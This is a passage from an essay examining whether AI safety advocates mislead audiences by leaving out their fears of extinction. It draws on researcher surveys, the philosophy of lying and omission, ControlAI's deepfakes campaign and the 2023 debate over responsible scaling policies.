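8. Joe Carlsmith's "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (2021)

Steinhardt's posts ranked first on all three ratings. Carlsmith's talk ranked last on two and tied for last with Cotra's essay on the third, agreement. In their written answers, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fears. Gates and Burns noted that effective altruists tended to like the lowest-rated pieces, and concluded that researchers needed short technical introductions written by other researchers.

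Steinhardt's posts are mainly about how machine learning systems gain unexpected abilities as they grow, with little about AI risk. One commenter pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. Another suspected that researchers objected to the content itself, however it was presented, and suggested asking how much each piece had changed their minds. People can like a text because it makes few claims they would find hard to believe, so the ratings don't show which piece would have persuaded researchers that the danger was real.

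The second-ranked piece doesn't fit the case for softening well. In the talk *Risks from advanced AI*, Gates (2022) argued early and openly that AI whose goals don't match its makers' poses an existential risk, and researchers still liked it. One commenter guessed that someone who read Steinhardt would carry on as before, while someone who watched Gates would at least learn the basic argument for catastrophe. The talk was partly about what other researchers thought, which may have made it easier to accept. Participants also knew that Gates, who was surveying them, had given the talk, but Gates doubted that this helped much, since they seemed happy to criticise. Another commenter thought that the authors' standing mattered more than the arguments, and proposed swapping the names on the pieces to find out. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but the pilot couldn't separate its effect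 from those of other factors. These results support writing for researchers in a style they respect, but they are much weaker evidence that extinction has to be left out.

Commenters also argued about whether anyone should choose material this way. One saw value in introducing an idea as uncontroversially as possible, so that it fits what people already think and then starts to suggest things they hadn't considered. Months later, those people might be readier for the argument about extinction, or have worked it out for themselves. Another commenter found this frightening because the technique would work just as well for a false conclusion, and wanted nothing to do with arguments that succeed that way.

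The first participant replied that he had never suggested saying anything untrue, and that he would welcome the same approach from someone who thought AI posed no existential risk. He thought drawing attention to a topic was more respectful than pushing for a conclusion, because it left people free to notice that the speaker was wrong. This is a fair answer if the speaker eventually states the conclusion, or does so when asked, but it is weaker if listeners never learn that there was one, since they can hardly reject an argument they haven't heard.

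### What happened in longer interviews

Gates had already tried a franker approach on a larger group. In February and March 2022 they interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted work to one of two major conferences. Gates first asked whether and when AI would become generally capable, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. Gates used the example of an AI chief executive ordered to maximise profit without exploiting people. The second was that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

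Fifty-five of the 97 said at some point that the first argument was valid. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment before, while 76% had heard of AI safety, so the milder label was much better known than the idea that most worried the people using it.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of them to ask about the effects. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reported being surprised that 82 replied. Of those, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, though Gates hadn't asked everyone about it.

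These figures are encouraging for anyone who wants to explain the danger to researchers directly. They don't prove that the interviews persuaded people, because the follow-up question didn't cover which way their beliefs had changed and there was no comparison group. But researchers listened to the central argument, many accepted it, and nearly all of those contacted were still willing to answer an email about it half a year later. Gates went through the mechanism step by step, as Hobbhahn recommended. Together the two accounts suggest that researchers in 2022 needed an explanation of the danger more than they needed to be shielded from the subject.

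### Researchers after ChatGPT

By the following year, speakers had less reason to assume that researchers would dismiss the risk of extinction. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, in the study that van Erven regretted joining. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

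In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that their colleagues should take a danger seriously and that those who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it. Such a person might welcome a candid speaker who gave a moderate estimate. About 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and those already interested in safety were probably more likely to reply.

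Field also ran a test that bears directly on softening. Each participant read one of four passages, assigned at random, and rated nine statements about AI before and after:

- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which had come fifth in the pilot
- part of an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
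- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and Field found no significant difference between the passages. Participants found Russell's the most convincing. If talk of existential risk reliably put experts off, the WIRED article should have had an advantage, but Field didn't find one. However, only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. We can also learn little from it about a 30-minute conversation, in which the listener can object and get an answer.

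More recent interviews show researchers discussing ideas that many of their predecessors had considered science fiction. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in summer 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. One, a scientist at a leading company, defended the word "singularity" even though people mock it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. The sample leaned towards people who had thought about the subject, because the interviewers had looked for authors who had written about it and asked participants to suggest others.

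In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The claim that researchers will stop listening at the mention of extinction describes 2016, and perhaps 2022, much better than the present. Speakers still have to explain how a catastrophe would happen, and some academics will remain unconvinced.

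### The public record

The broadest defence of softened messaging is that nobody hid anything, because the graver view was in print for anyone who looked. If this is right, a speaker could leave extinction out of every talk in their career without concealing what people in the field believed.

Plenty had been said about the dangers of AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview. Before his book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Nick Bostrom and a colleague wrote to the 100 most-cited AI researchers to ask how they saw the field's future. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter, which gives the book's full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine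 intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

Funders were also open about their concern with existential risk. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for safety research, was stating this concern in 2015. A researcher who wondered why Open Philanthropy was paying for alignment work could have found the answer in an afternoon. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked there when they produced the pieces that did so badly in the pilot. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he raised it to more than 10% the following year.

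The defence succeeds for these people. It is weaker for the main targets of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, who had published nothing of the kind. An official who had read Bostrom's book would still not have known whether the policy adviser they were meeting agreed with it.

The record also covered the danger much more fully than what to do about it. Leahy and Gabe said that many safety researchers wanted everyone to quit, but a reader would hardly have guessed this from Altman and Legg, who had written about the risk while building the technology. Published worries about extinction also wouldn't reveal that someone who favoured a smaller measure as the best on offer would have preferred a halt.

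A listener who hears that AI safety is about reliable software has no particular reason to search for the speaker's views on human extinction. The academics who thought the field was about self-driving cars could have corrected themselves by reading any of these works, but they hadn't. Years of publication had evidently not made up for what they were hearing in person.

Old publications also may not reflect their authors' current views. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano, whose 2019 talk was in the pilot, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

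In 2026, after many public warnings, Coxon thought insiders were still toning down what they said. When he resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he heard the same people express fear, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Most of them work for companies whose heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If Coxon described his colleagues correctly, insiders can still sound much calmer to reporters than they feel, even after their companies' leaders have publicly acknowledged the danger.

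## When leaving out a belief becomes deception

Sounding calmer than one feels isn't lying in the ordinary sense of the word. Leahy and Gabe argued that it can be, and the reply to their essay with the most votes objected to that claim. The dispute is partly about what "lying" means and partly about when someone who says nothing false has still deceived a listener. Philosophers have worked on both questions.

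### Lying, misleading and withholding

Philosophers have never settled on one definition of lying. The most widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions:

1. The speaker makes a statement.
2. The speaker believes the statement is false.
3. The speaker addresses it to another person.
4. The speaker intends that person to believe it.

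A true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be there, but the prisoner has still lied.

On this definition, a "lie of omission" is not a lie, because someone who says nothing has made no statement. But silence can amount to a statement when everyone understands it as an answer. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror kept his hand down in response to questions, and the law treated this as a false "no" and therefore perjury. If an official asked a roomful of advisers to raise a hand if they feared extinction, an adviser who feared it but kept a hand down would be giving a similar false answer.

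A person can mislead someone without saying anything false. In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021) gives the example of a person who knows little about statistics. They would be lying if they said "I'm an expert on statistics", but they could also mislead by saying, truthfully, that they have appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission panel.

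The British philosopher of language Paul Grice explained how true remarks can mislead. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and will say enough of what is relevant. When a remark falls short, they look for a reason. In Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a reference for a former student applying for a philosophy post, and says only that the student's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. It depends on what the reader had reason to expect, since the same remarks in an attendance report would imply nothing about the student's ability in philosophy.

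An omission can mislead in the same way. If an official asks a safety specialist what could go wrong with AI, and the specialist talks for ten minutes about chatbots that give bad medical advice, the official will probably assume that this is the worst risk.

Philosophers disagree about when withholding a belief, or simply not volunteering it, becomes deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted it as deception to let someone go on believing something false, or even to let them go on without a true belief. Others reply that keeping someone from learning the capital of Estonia is different from deceiving them into thinking it is Riga. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes an intermediate position, that withholding becomes deception when the uninformed person draws a false conclusion, and deliberate deception when the speaker wanted them to. This position is the most useful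 for softened messaging because it considers both what the listener concluded and what the speaker hoped for.

Alfour's definition is much broader. In *On Lies and Liars* he described a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. The definition doesn't require a statement, and he accepted that people can lie by accident. Some writers, including the psychologist Paul Ekman, also count withholding information as lying, but only when the person means to deceive.

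One commenter asked who has to do the predicting under the definition. It can't be the speaker at the time, or nobody could lie by accident. It can't be the listeners either, because listeners who predicted being misled would discount what they heard and not become more wrong. If it is someone who knows all the facts, nobody can apply the definition in practice. Alfour could answer that a reasonable person in the speaker's place should have predicted the effect. People usually judge carelessness that way, but carelessness is a different accusation from lying, and usually a milder one.

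### Whether misleading is any better than lying

If the objectors say "misleading" instead of "lying", how much they concede depends on how the two compare morally, and many people feel that misleading is less bad. In a case that Saul has discussed, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since been killed. Many people think it would be better for the doctor to say "I saw him yesterday and he was fine", which is true but misleading, than "He's fine", which is a lie.

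Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argued that misleading someone without lying is no better than lying, all else being equal, and that outside a few special contexts a person who feels a need to deceive might as well lie. According to Webber's (2023) summary of her argument, lying and misleading can have the same intention and outcome, and even their means are similar, because both use the ordinary rules of conversation to produce a false belief.

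Clea Rees went further in *Better lie* (2014), arguing that misleading is generally worse than lying. She reasoned that a liar needs the listener only to accept an assertion, while a misleader also needs the listener to work out an unspoken meaning, and so exploits more of the listener's trust and goodwill. On her view, an adviser who takes care to say nothing false while steering an official towards a false conclusion uses the official's own reasoning to deceive them.

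Sam Berstler defends the more common intuition that lying is worse than misleading. She argues that liars, unlike misleaders, act unfairly towards everyone else who shares their language. Emanuel Viebahn replies that some lies involve no such unfairness, and that fairness isn't the only moral difference between lying and misleading. In *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, Alex Barber contrasts Saul's argument with Seana Shiffrin's view that lying is wrong in a distinctive way, and concludes that the debate needs a separate notion of dishonesty.

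These philosophers are comparing two ways of deceiving, and their disagreement does little to excuse either. If an adviser meant to leave an official with a false belief, having said only true things is at best a mitigating circumstance. But the comparison covers only speakers who set out to deceive, not someone who merely failed to mention extinction.

Saul makes an exception for the witness box, according to the Times Higher Education review of her book, *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*. Someone told Alfour that leaving things out can't be lying, because the courtroom oath has to add "the whole truth". Alfour thought this was the worst feedback he had received. It is a reasonable point about the word "lying", but the oath also shows that some people owe their listeners the whole truth. A policy adviser has sworn no oath, but an official may depend on the adviser about as heavily as a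 jury depends on a witness.

### The minimum-wage reply

The most popular reply to Leahy and Gabe came from a commenter named Daniel, who accused them of winning the argument by defining a loaded word to suit themselves. He wrote that people would call what Leahy and Gabe described a "lie by omission" at most. He thought it was far from obvious that such omissions are as bad as outright lies, and said most people don't think they are.

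He then described a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but argues for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. He said this isn't remotely dishonest unless the campaigner misrepresents the preference for $20 elsewhere. Likewise, someone could think that a perfect society would pause AI development and still argue sincerely for something weaker, given the society we have.

Another reader found this pedantic, since everyone could tell what the essay meant. Daniel answered that he objected to such rhetorical tricks because he thought they make it harder for people to find out what is true, not because of their style.

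Daniel was right about the word, and his example works for the case he described. Voters know that campaigners ask for what they think they can get. Someone deciding whether $15 is a good idea loses little by not knowing that the campaigner would have preferred $20.

But the advisers Leahy and Gabe had in mind were withholding both a preference for a stronger policy, like the preference for $20, and a belief that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. The wage campaigner is hiding no comparable belief about the facts. A closer comparison would be an engineer who thinks a bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing in the next decade. She would like the council to close it but knows it won't, so she proposes better guard rails instead. The guard rails would prevent some accidents, and she means everything she says about them, but the councillors go home believing that the bridge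 is sound.

Daniel's reply therefore defends speakers who ask for less than they want, but it is a much weaker defense of speakers who let listeners think the danger is smaller than the speakers believe it is.

### Five tests

"Misleading" covers everything from a clumsy talk to a planned deception. Five questions help to tell them apart, and none of them requires anyone to decide what counts as a lie:

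1. What does the listener come to believe?
2. Did the speaker intend it?
3. Would the speaker answer truthfully if asked?
4. Would the listener object on learning the motive?
5. Does the speaker's role create a duty to volunteer the belief?

A speaker who leaves out a belief deceives the listener if the listener forms a false belief and the speaker wanted that. If no false belief forms, the speaker has at most withheld something. In many real cases, which fall between these two, the speaker foresaw the false belief and didn't mind.

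One test of the speaker's intention is whether the plan would still have worked if the listener had guessed the truth. Hobbhahn's half-hour conversations with academics would have, since he often went on to raise extinction himself. The tactical adviser in Leahy and Gabe's essay keeps quiet because officials would pay less attention if they knew what the adviser fears, so the plan depends on their not knowing. It doesn't strictly require them to believe anything false, but an official who meets the same adviser every month will form some opinion of those fears, and it will probably be wrong.

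A speaker's willingness to answer questions counts in their favour, but a true answer can still mislead. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* includes the example of Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", which would have been true if the relationship had already ended. A safety researcher who is asked "Why do you work on this?" and replies that AI systems fail in unfamiliar conditions may be misleading the listener in a similar way. To avoid this, the answer has to include the researcher's actual motivation.

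Whether the listener would object on finding out is a less reliable test. An official might think the idea of human extinction is silly and, for that reason alone, be annoyed to learn that an adviser fears it. The annoyance would show that the information mattered to the official, but not that the adviser had a duty to disclose it.

The question about roles deals with most of readers' objections to Alfour's broad definition. One commenter sarcastically asked readers to name their five most controversial political opinions, since by that definition leaving them out would be lying. Another wondered whether a president lies by not disclosing details of military hardware. The same commenter was contractually barred from revealing some things learned at work, and asked what would count as an honest answer when those things affected it. None of these people owes the listener the information, and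 all of them can say openly that they won't discuss the subject, which at least lets the listener know that something is missing.

Selecting what to say cannot be deceptive in itself. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out that even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good. The duty to volunteer a belief is strongest when listeners rely on the speaker to do so, as patients rely on doctors and councillors rely on engineers.

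Only the speaker can apply Soares's test with confidence, but outsiders can make some use of these five. They can ask listeners what they concluded and look at what the speaker's job was.

### How much a silence misleads

The effect of leaving something out depends on what the listener expects. Suppose a listener thinks that 20% of the people who give talks on AI safety fear extinction, and that 90% of the talks by those who don't fear it are only about robustness. The listener then hears a talk that is only about robustness. How likely is it that this speaker fears extinction?

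A listener's estimate of the chance that a speaker who talks only about robustness is worried depends on how often the listener thinks worried speakers give such talks. Out of 100 speakers, 20 are worried and 80 are not, and 72 of the 80 (90%) would talk only about robustness. If 14 of the 20 worried speakers (70%) would too, the chance that this speaker is worried is 14 out of 86, or about 16%. If only 2 of the 20 (10%) would, the chance is 2 out of 74, or about 3%.

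| How often the listener expects worried speakers to discuss only robustness | Worried speakers giving such a talk | Unworried speakers giving such a talk | Chance that this speaker is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 14 | 72 | about 16% |
| 10% of the time | 2 | 72 | about 3% |

In the top row, the talk has hardly changed the listener's mind. In the bottom row, the listener thinks anyone with such a fear would surely mention it, so they take the silence as strong evidence that the speaker doesn't have it.

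Both listeners reasoned correctly from their assumptions, but a wrong assumption produces a wrong estimate. If worried speakers actually leave out extinction 70% of the time but the listener assumes 10%, the listener's estimate will be 3% when it should be 16%.

The mistake gets worse when the listener tries to judge the whole field. Suppose that 6 of the 20 worried speakers state their fear openly, and the other 14 give the robustness talk instead. A listener who believes that nine in ten worried speakers state their fear openly will estimate that about 7 speakers are worried, instead of 20. Leahy and Gabe described something like this when they complained that people kept telling them they were in a small minority.

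Leaving out a belief misleads people more when they expect candour. This partly supports the defence that academic papers customarily omit their authors' larger fears, because a reader who knows the custom won't infer much from the omission. The same talk may also be more misleading in 2026 than it was in 2016, because the heads of the leading AI companies have since signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and a listener can now reasonably expect a worried specialist to mention that risk.

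The arithmetic does not apply to a listener who has never thought about extinction, as many had not before 2023, because they have no estimate for the talk to lower. They leave knowing no more about the subject than before, which is closer to withholding than to deception, unless they conclude that the speaker has described everything AI safety is about.

### A paper, a talk and a policy group

Researchers who privately fear human extinction from AI might publish a technical paper on robustness without mentioning that fear. Readers would correctly learn that a certain method makes image classifiers fail less often in fog. Few would infer anything about the researchers' view of humanity's prospects, because papers rarely discuss such things. A reader who learned of the fear later might be surprised, but would have no reason to trust the results less. The researchers' role obliges them to report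 their methods and the weaknesses of their results, and leaving out the fear is a mild case of withholding. But if the introduction said that accidents with self-driving cars were the most serious danger from AI, and the researchers didn't believe it, that would be a lie on the standard definition.

A talk is harder to judge, even when the speaker will answer honestly if asked. Listeners often form an impression of what a speaker cares about. One question from the audience can correct that impression for everyone in the room, and a speaker who welcomes the question clearly isn't keeping a secret. But people rarely ask about a possibility that hasn't occurred to them, and if nobody asks, those who got the wrong impression will leave with it. The speaker could prevent this by saying near the end, "I also work on this because I'm worried about something much worse, and I'm happy to talk about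 it." The rest of the talk can still be as technical as the audience likes.

The policy group has the weakest defence. Such a group might spend five years briefing officials on fraud, procurement and bioweapons without mentioning extinction, even though most of its staff think extinction is the main danger from AI. Officials would expect it to raise its biggest worry early, so its silence, as in the 10% case, would leave them nearly certain that it isn't worried about extinction. They also rely on it to tell them what is dangerous. The group would find it hard to go five years without saying something false, because somebody will eventually ask it for a list of the most serious risks from AI, and a list without extinction on it would meet all four conditions for a lie.

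A group's staff may disagree with one another. If two people out of ten fear extinction, their employer isn't hiding a belief by not mentioning extinction. The group might also have a good reason for its choice of work, such as a better chance of success against bioweapons, and it could give that reason along with its view of the larger danger.

Alfour has applied a similar standard to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He wrote in 2026 that if its people care mainly about extinction, it is bad that its report on trends in AI doesn't mention the subject. The standard is harder to apply here because a government report gives an institution's findings, and readers don't usually take it as a record of what the staff fear. Officials at the institute would have a stronger duty to be frank when ministers ask them for advice.

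### ControlAI's deepfakes campaign

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns ControlAI, the nonprofit that Alfour advises. Two months after Leahy and Gabe published their essay, ControlAI began a campaign against deepfakes, AI-made voices, images or videos that imitate people without their consent and that a reasonable viewer would take for real. The campaign ran until June 2024. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 UK legislators publicly backed its policy and that its coalition partners came mainly from outside the AI risk field.

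ControlAI argued for the policy entirely from the harm that deepfakes do. Its *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) said that deepfake sexual content had risen by over 400% and deepfake fraud by 3,000% from 2022 to 2023, and warned about the coming elections. It proposed making AI developers legally liable as well as the people who make the fakes. *Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), a longer report, extended liability to companies that supply computing power, which would have to take reasonable steps to monitor how customers used it. Extinction comes up only in the report's list of references, in the title of an earlier paper by Miotti and Wasil.

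The argument about the campaign broke out two years later on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Alfour's essay *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). Alfour wrote that ControlAI began with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, to get its funding going. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the campaign page misleading. He said it made deepfakes out to be a much bigger problem than they are, used "extremely cherry-picked statistics" and offered no real arguments.

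Habryka also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith. He wrote that he would be surprised if its people really thought deepfakes were so bad, and that he suspected they mostly wanted to slow AI down. He thought anyone who set extinction aside would see that regulating AI heavily because of deepfakes would do more harm than good.

Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone about deepfakes. He said its page argued that deepfakes make scams and identity theft easier, that people use them to make pornography of others without consent, and that anyone with a photo of you can make one. Most people find such pornography abhorrent, he said, and consider it a moral priority. He added that the page was written for the public and that the fuller case was in the report. He asked Habryka how serious he thought ControlAI had made the problem sound, and invited him to set out his case against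 regulation, which Alfour said he had never seen.

Habryka has a point about the statistics. Miotti and Wasil took the fraud figure from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks, and a rise of 3,000% means little unless we know how much fraud there was to begin with. But their report also describes more than 30 girls at a New Jersey school whose classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them, and over 100 fake advertisements showing Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. A legislator could care about these cases whatever they thought about extinction.

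Alfour's defence of the page doesn't answer the separate charge about motive. By his own definition, people lie when they predictably leave others wrong about what they believe. ControlAI told visitors to the page that new laws were essential "to keep humanity in control of deepfakes", with little hint of its larger worry. A legislator who knew ControlAI only from this campaign would probably have thought it was concerned mainly with deepfakes.

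ControlAI had not kept that worry secret, though. Shortly before, it had campaigned around the UK's international summit on AI safety. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists as one result a speech in which the prime minister recognised AI as a major extinction risk. A legislator who asked what else the group worked on would very likely have got an honest answer.

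ControlAI could also have told them without being asked, with little downside. The Future of Life Institute was campaigning against deepfakes in the same coalition, and a note to editors on one of its press releases said the institute was best known for its 2023 letter calling for a pause on advanced AI. The note doesn't mention extinction, but a journalist reading it would learn that the institute has a larger concern and where to look for it.

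ControlAI's motive can't be inferred from the design of its proposal. Making developers and computing companies answerable for misuse would suit someone who wanted more control over advanced AI in general, but also someone who cared only about deepfakes, because software can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. The charge of bad faith depends on whether ControlAI's staff would have supported the same law if they had thought AI posed no risk of extinction. If they would have, they gave legislators sincere reasons and left out a further one. If Habryka is right that they wouldn't have, they were asking legislators to act on reasons they themselves found insufficient, which would be deception even if every figure on the page were correct.

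## The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

In October 2023, Leahy and Gabe accused particular people and organisations of hiding a belief that AI development should stop. At about the same time, three leading supporters of responsible scaling policies put their views on stopping in writing. This dispute therefore left a better record of what people believed than the ControlAI case, where nobody outside the organisation knows what its staff would have thought of a deepfakes law if they had never worried about extinction.

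### What the policies proposed

A responsible scaling policy is an AI company's published commitment to tie further development to safety measures matched to its models' capabilities. Paul Christiano did much of the design. He ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team, ARC Evals, later became the separate nonprofit METR. The team published an outline in September 2023. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a company should settle five things in advance:

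- which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to go on
- which protections it needs in order to contain them
- how it will test for those abilities early enough
- whether it is prepared to pause if an ability appears before the protections are ready
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word

If a model could give a terrorist step-by-step help making a bioweapon, the company would have to make sure that users couldn't get that help and that nobody could steal the model. If it couldn't prevent the misuse, it would have to stop using the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent the theft, it would have to delay building similar models until it improved its security.

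On paper, a responsible scaling policy could be very strict. METR wrote that for AI that might cause human extinction, a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause. But METR also wrote that a company might in some cases continue if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe.

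By the middle of October only Anthropic had adopted such a policy.

### The accusation

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, published on 24 October, Leahy and Gabe called these policies the newest example of the concealment they criticised. They said many people in AI safety endorsed the policies far more loudly than they voiced their private belief that all progress towards AGI should stop. As a result, they wrote, people they talked to about a halt kept telling them there was no need to stop because there was an acceptable way to continue.

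Leahy and Gabe named the people and organisations they were criticising. On a podcast on 6 October, Amodei had described building as fast as possible and stopping as two extremes, and said that stopping "doesn't make much sense to me either", though he had some sympathy for it. ARC had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". Leahy and Gabe described Christiano's silence as the loudest of all, and said companies were using his policies for safetywashing, which means presenting work or companies as contributing to safety when they do little to reduce the risk. They also wanted Open Philanthropy, the funder, to say publicly that progress should stop.

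The complaint about ARC's phrase was a good one. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices*, a copy of the original September text, places the middle ground between people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and "seek things like moratoriums", and people who think it is too early to worry. A reader who knew nothing else would see a halt as one of two extremes, and would not guess that the main designer of the compromise thought an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world.

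Ryan Greenblatt, a commenter on friendly terms with many of the groups being criticized, objected that calling something a pragmatic middle ground doesn't imply that nothing better exists. Another commenter, Joe Collman, replied that the problem was the phrase's loose suggestion that aiming for a pause wasn't sensible and that no argument against it was even needed. Greenblatt then conceded that ARC Evals would have done better to note that its conclusion wasn't obvious, though he didn't think this was a huge error.

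ARC Evals changed the text on 26 October, two days after the essay appeared. It replaced "A pragmatic middle ground" with "Broad appeal" and added a sentence explaining that the policies were not meant as a substitute for regulation. In a footnote, METR said it made the change because readers worried that it would seem to be calling conditional pauses a good substitute for an immediate pause, "if it could be achieved globally and ...". It added that views on pausing varied within the team.

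### What the three supporters said

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had helped draft the company's policy, published his defence, *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), on 14 October, ten days before the accusation. He praised pause campaigners for building public support but said they weren't asking for anything concrete. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, so they should campaign to get that condition written into companies' policies and then into law. He said he empathised with readers who wanted a permanent stop but didn't think it was "(yet) realistic".

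He didn't say in that post whether he would want a stop if he could have one. In a comment on Leahy and Gabe's essay, he said that if he had a magic button that would halt all progress towards AGI for 50 years, he would "absolutely press that button". A commenter said he had made a similar point in the first sentence of his post, but that sentence only praised campaigners for pushing in the right direction.

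Christiano replied within a day or so with a link to a post he said he had written the week before, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023). In it, he wrote that the safest course "in an ideal world" would be to pause at once and wait until people were better prepared. He meant a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered the production of some computing hardware. He thought this would be costly and politically difficult, and didn't want it to be the only option. Meanwhile, he considered it defensible for a company to continue if it had a good enough plan for noticing and reacting to danger.

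He also acknowledged the limits of voluntary policies. He thought very good policies might cut the risk by a factor of ten, but found it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction isn't "responsible". He suggested that the name "responsible scaling policy" might be wrong.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy published his answer to the accusation a few days later. He began by disclosing a considerable conflict of interest, since he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He had spent months helping to get scaling policies adopted, and people had told him he should say publicly whether he favoured a pause. A heading in *We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) reads, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He estimated a 10% to 90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI if people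 developed advanced AI soon and on something like the existing path. He thought the right pause, or series of pauses with small steps forward between them, might last decades.

He added that he hadn't held this view a few years earlier. He came to it because the latest models were already useful for safety research, and because he could no longer rule out that slightly bigger ones would be catastrophic.

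### Whether they had been hiding it

The charge against Christiano fails on the danger itself, because he had stated his estimate of it publicly. In October 2023, ControlAI had a truck driving around Parliament Square in London with a video of him giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. The back of the truck carried a slogan against responsible scaling. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC, described the truck in a comment under the essay and called it an attack on Christiano. Others thought it was fair advocacy.

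ControlAI had been campaigning anonymously. In the week before this argument, its website began naming Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Leahy and Gabe's company Conjecture, as the campaign's director.

The charge about stopping has more merit. All three men turned out to favour, under ideal conditions, much more drastic measures than the policies they were promoting, and Karnofsky's position is very close to the belief that Leahy and Gabe said people were hiding. Christiano replied that he often said the risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He may well have, but someone who had read only ARC's September text wouldn't have known it.

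On the other hand, Leahy and Gabe had said that anyone could prove them wrong by writing the belief down, and these three did. Christiano and Karnofsky said they did so because people had asked. That makes a policy of concealment unlikely. More likely, they were promoting the proposal under discussion, would have stated their first choice if asked, and hadn't noticed, or hadn't minded enough, how their emphasis affected other people's campaign. Karnofsky more or less conceded this, writing that his lack of active advocacy "could be confused with opposition to outcomes I actually support", and that supporters of the policies ought to be open about such things.

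These are only the people who answered, and they had public reputations to protect. As for the others, a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI 35 responsible scaling policies* recalled effective altruists in AI governance saying, roughly, that the pragmatists supported strong regulation but weren't allowed to say so, and would support it publicly when the time was right. The reader later came to think this was wrong or at least oversold. If it were true, the pragmatists were hiding a belief, but people may also have told this story to reassure themselves about colleagues who didn't want strong regulation.

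Part of the dispute was about tone. Leahy and Gabe wanted people to say that AGI progress would already have stopped "in a saner world". Richard Ngo, another commenter, asked how they would feel about "in an ideal world", which was almost exactly Christiano's wording. Someone replied that "ideal" makes stopping sound out of reach and the failure to stop nobody's fault, while "saner" condemns what people are doing now. Christiano and Karnofsky could share the essay's preference for a pause without accepting its criticism of their colleagues.

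### The disagreement about pauses

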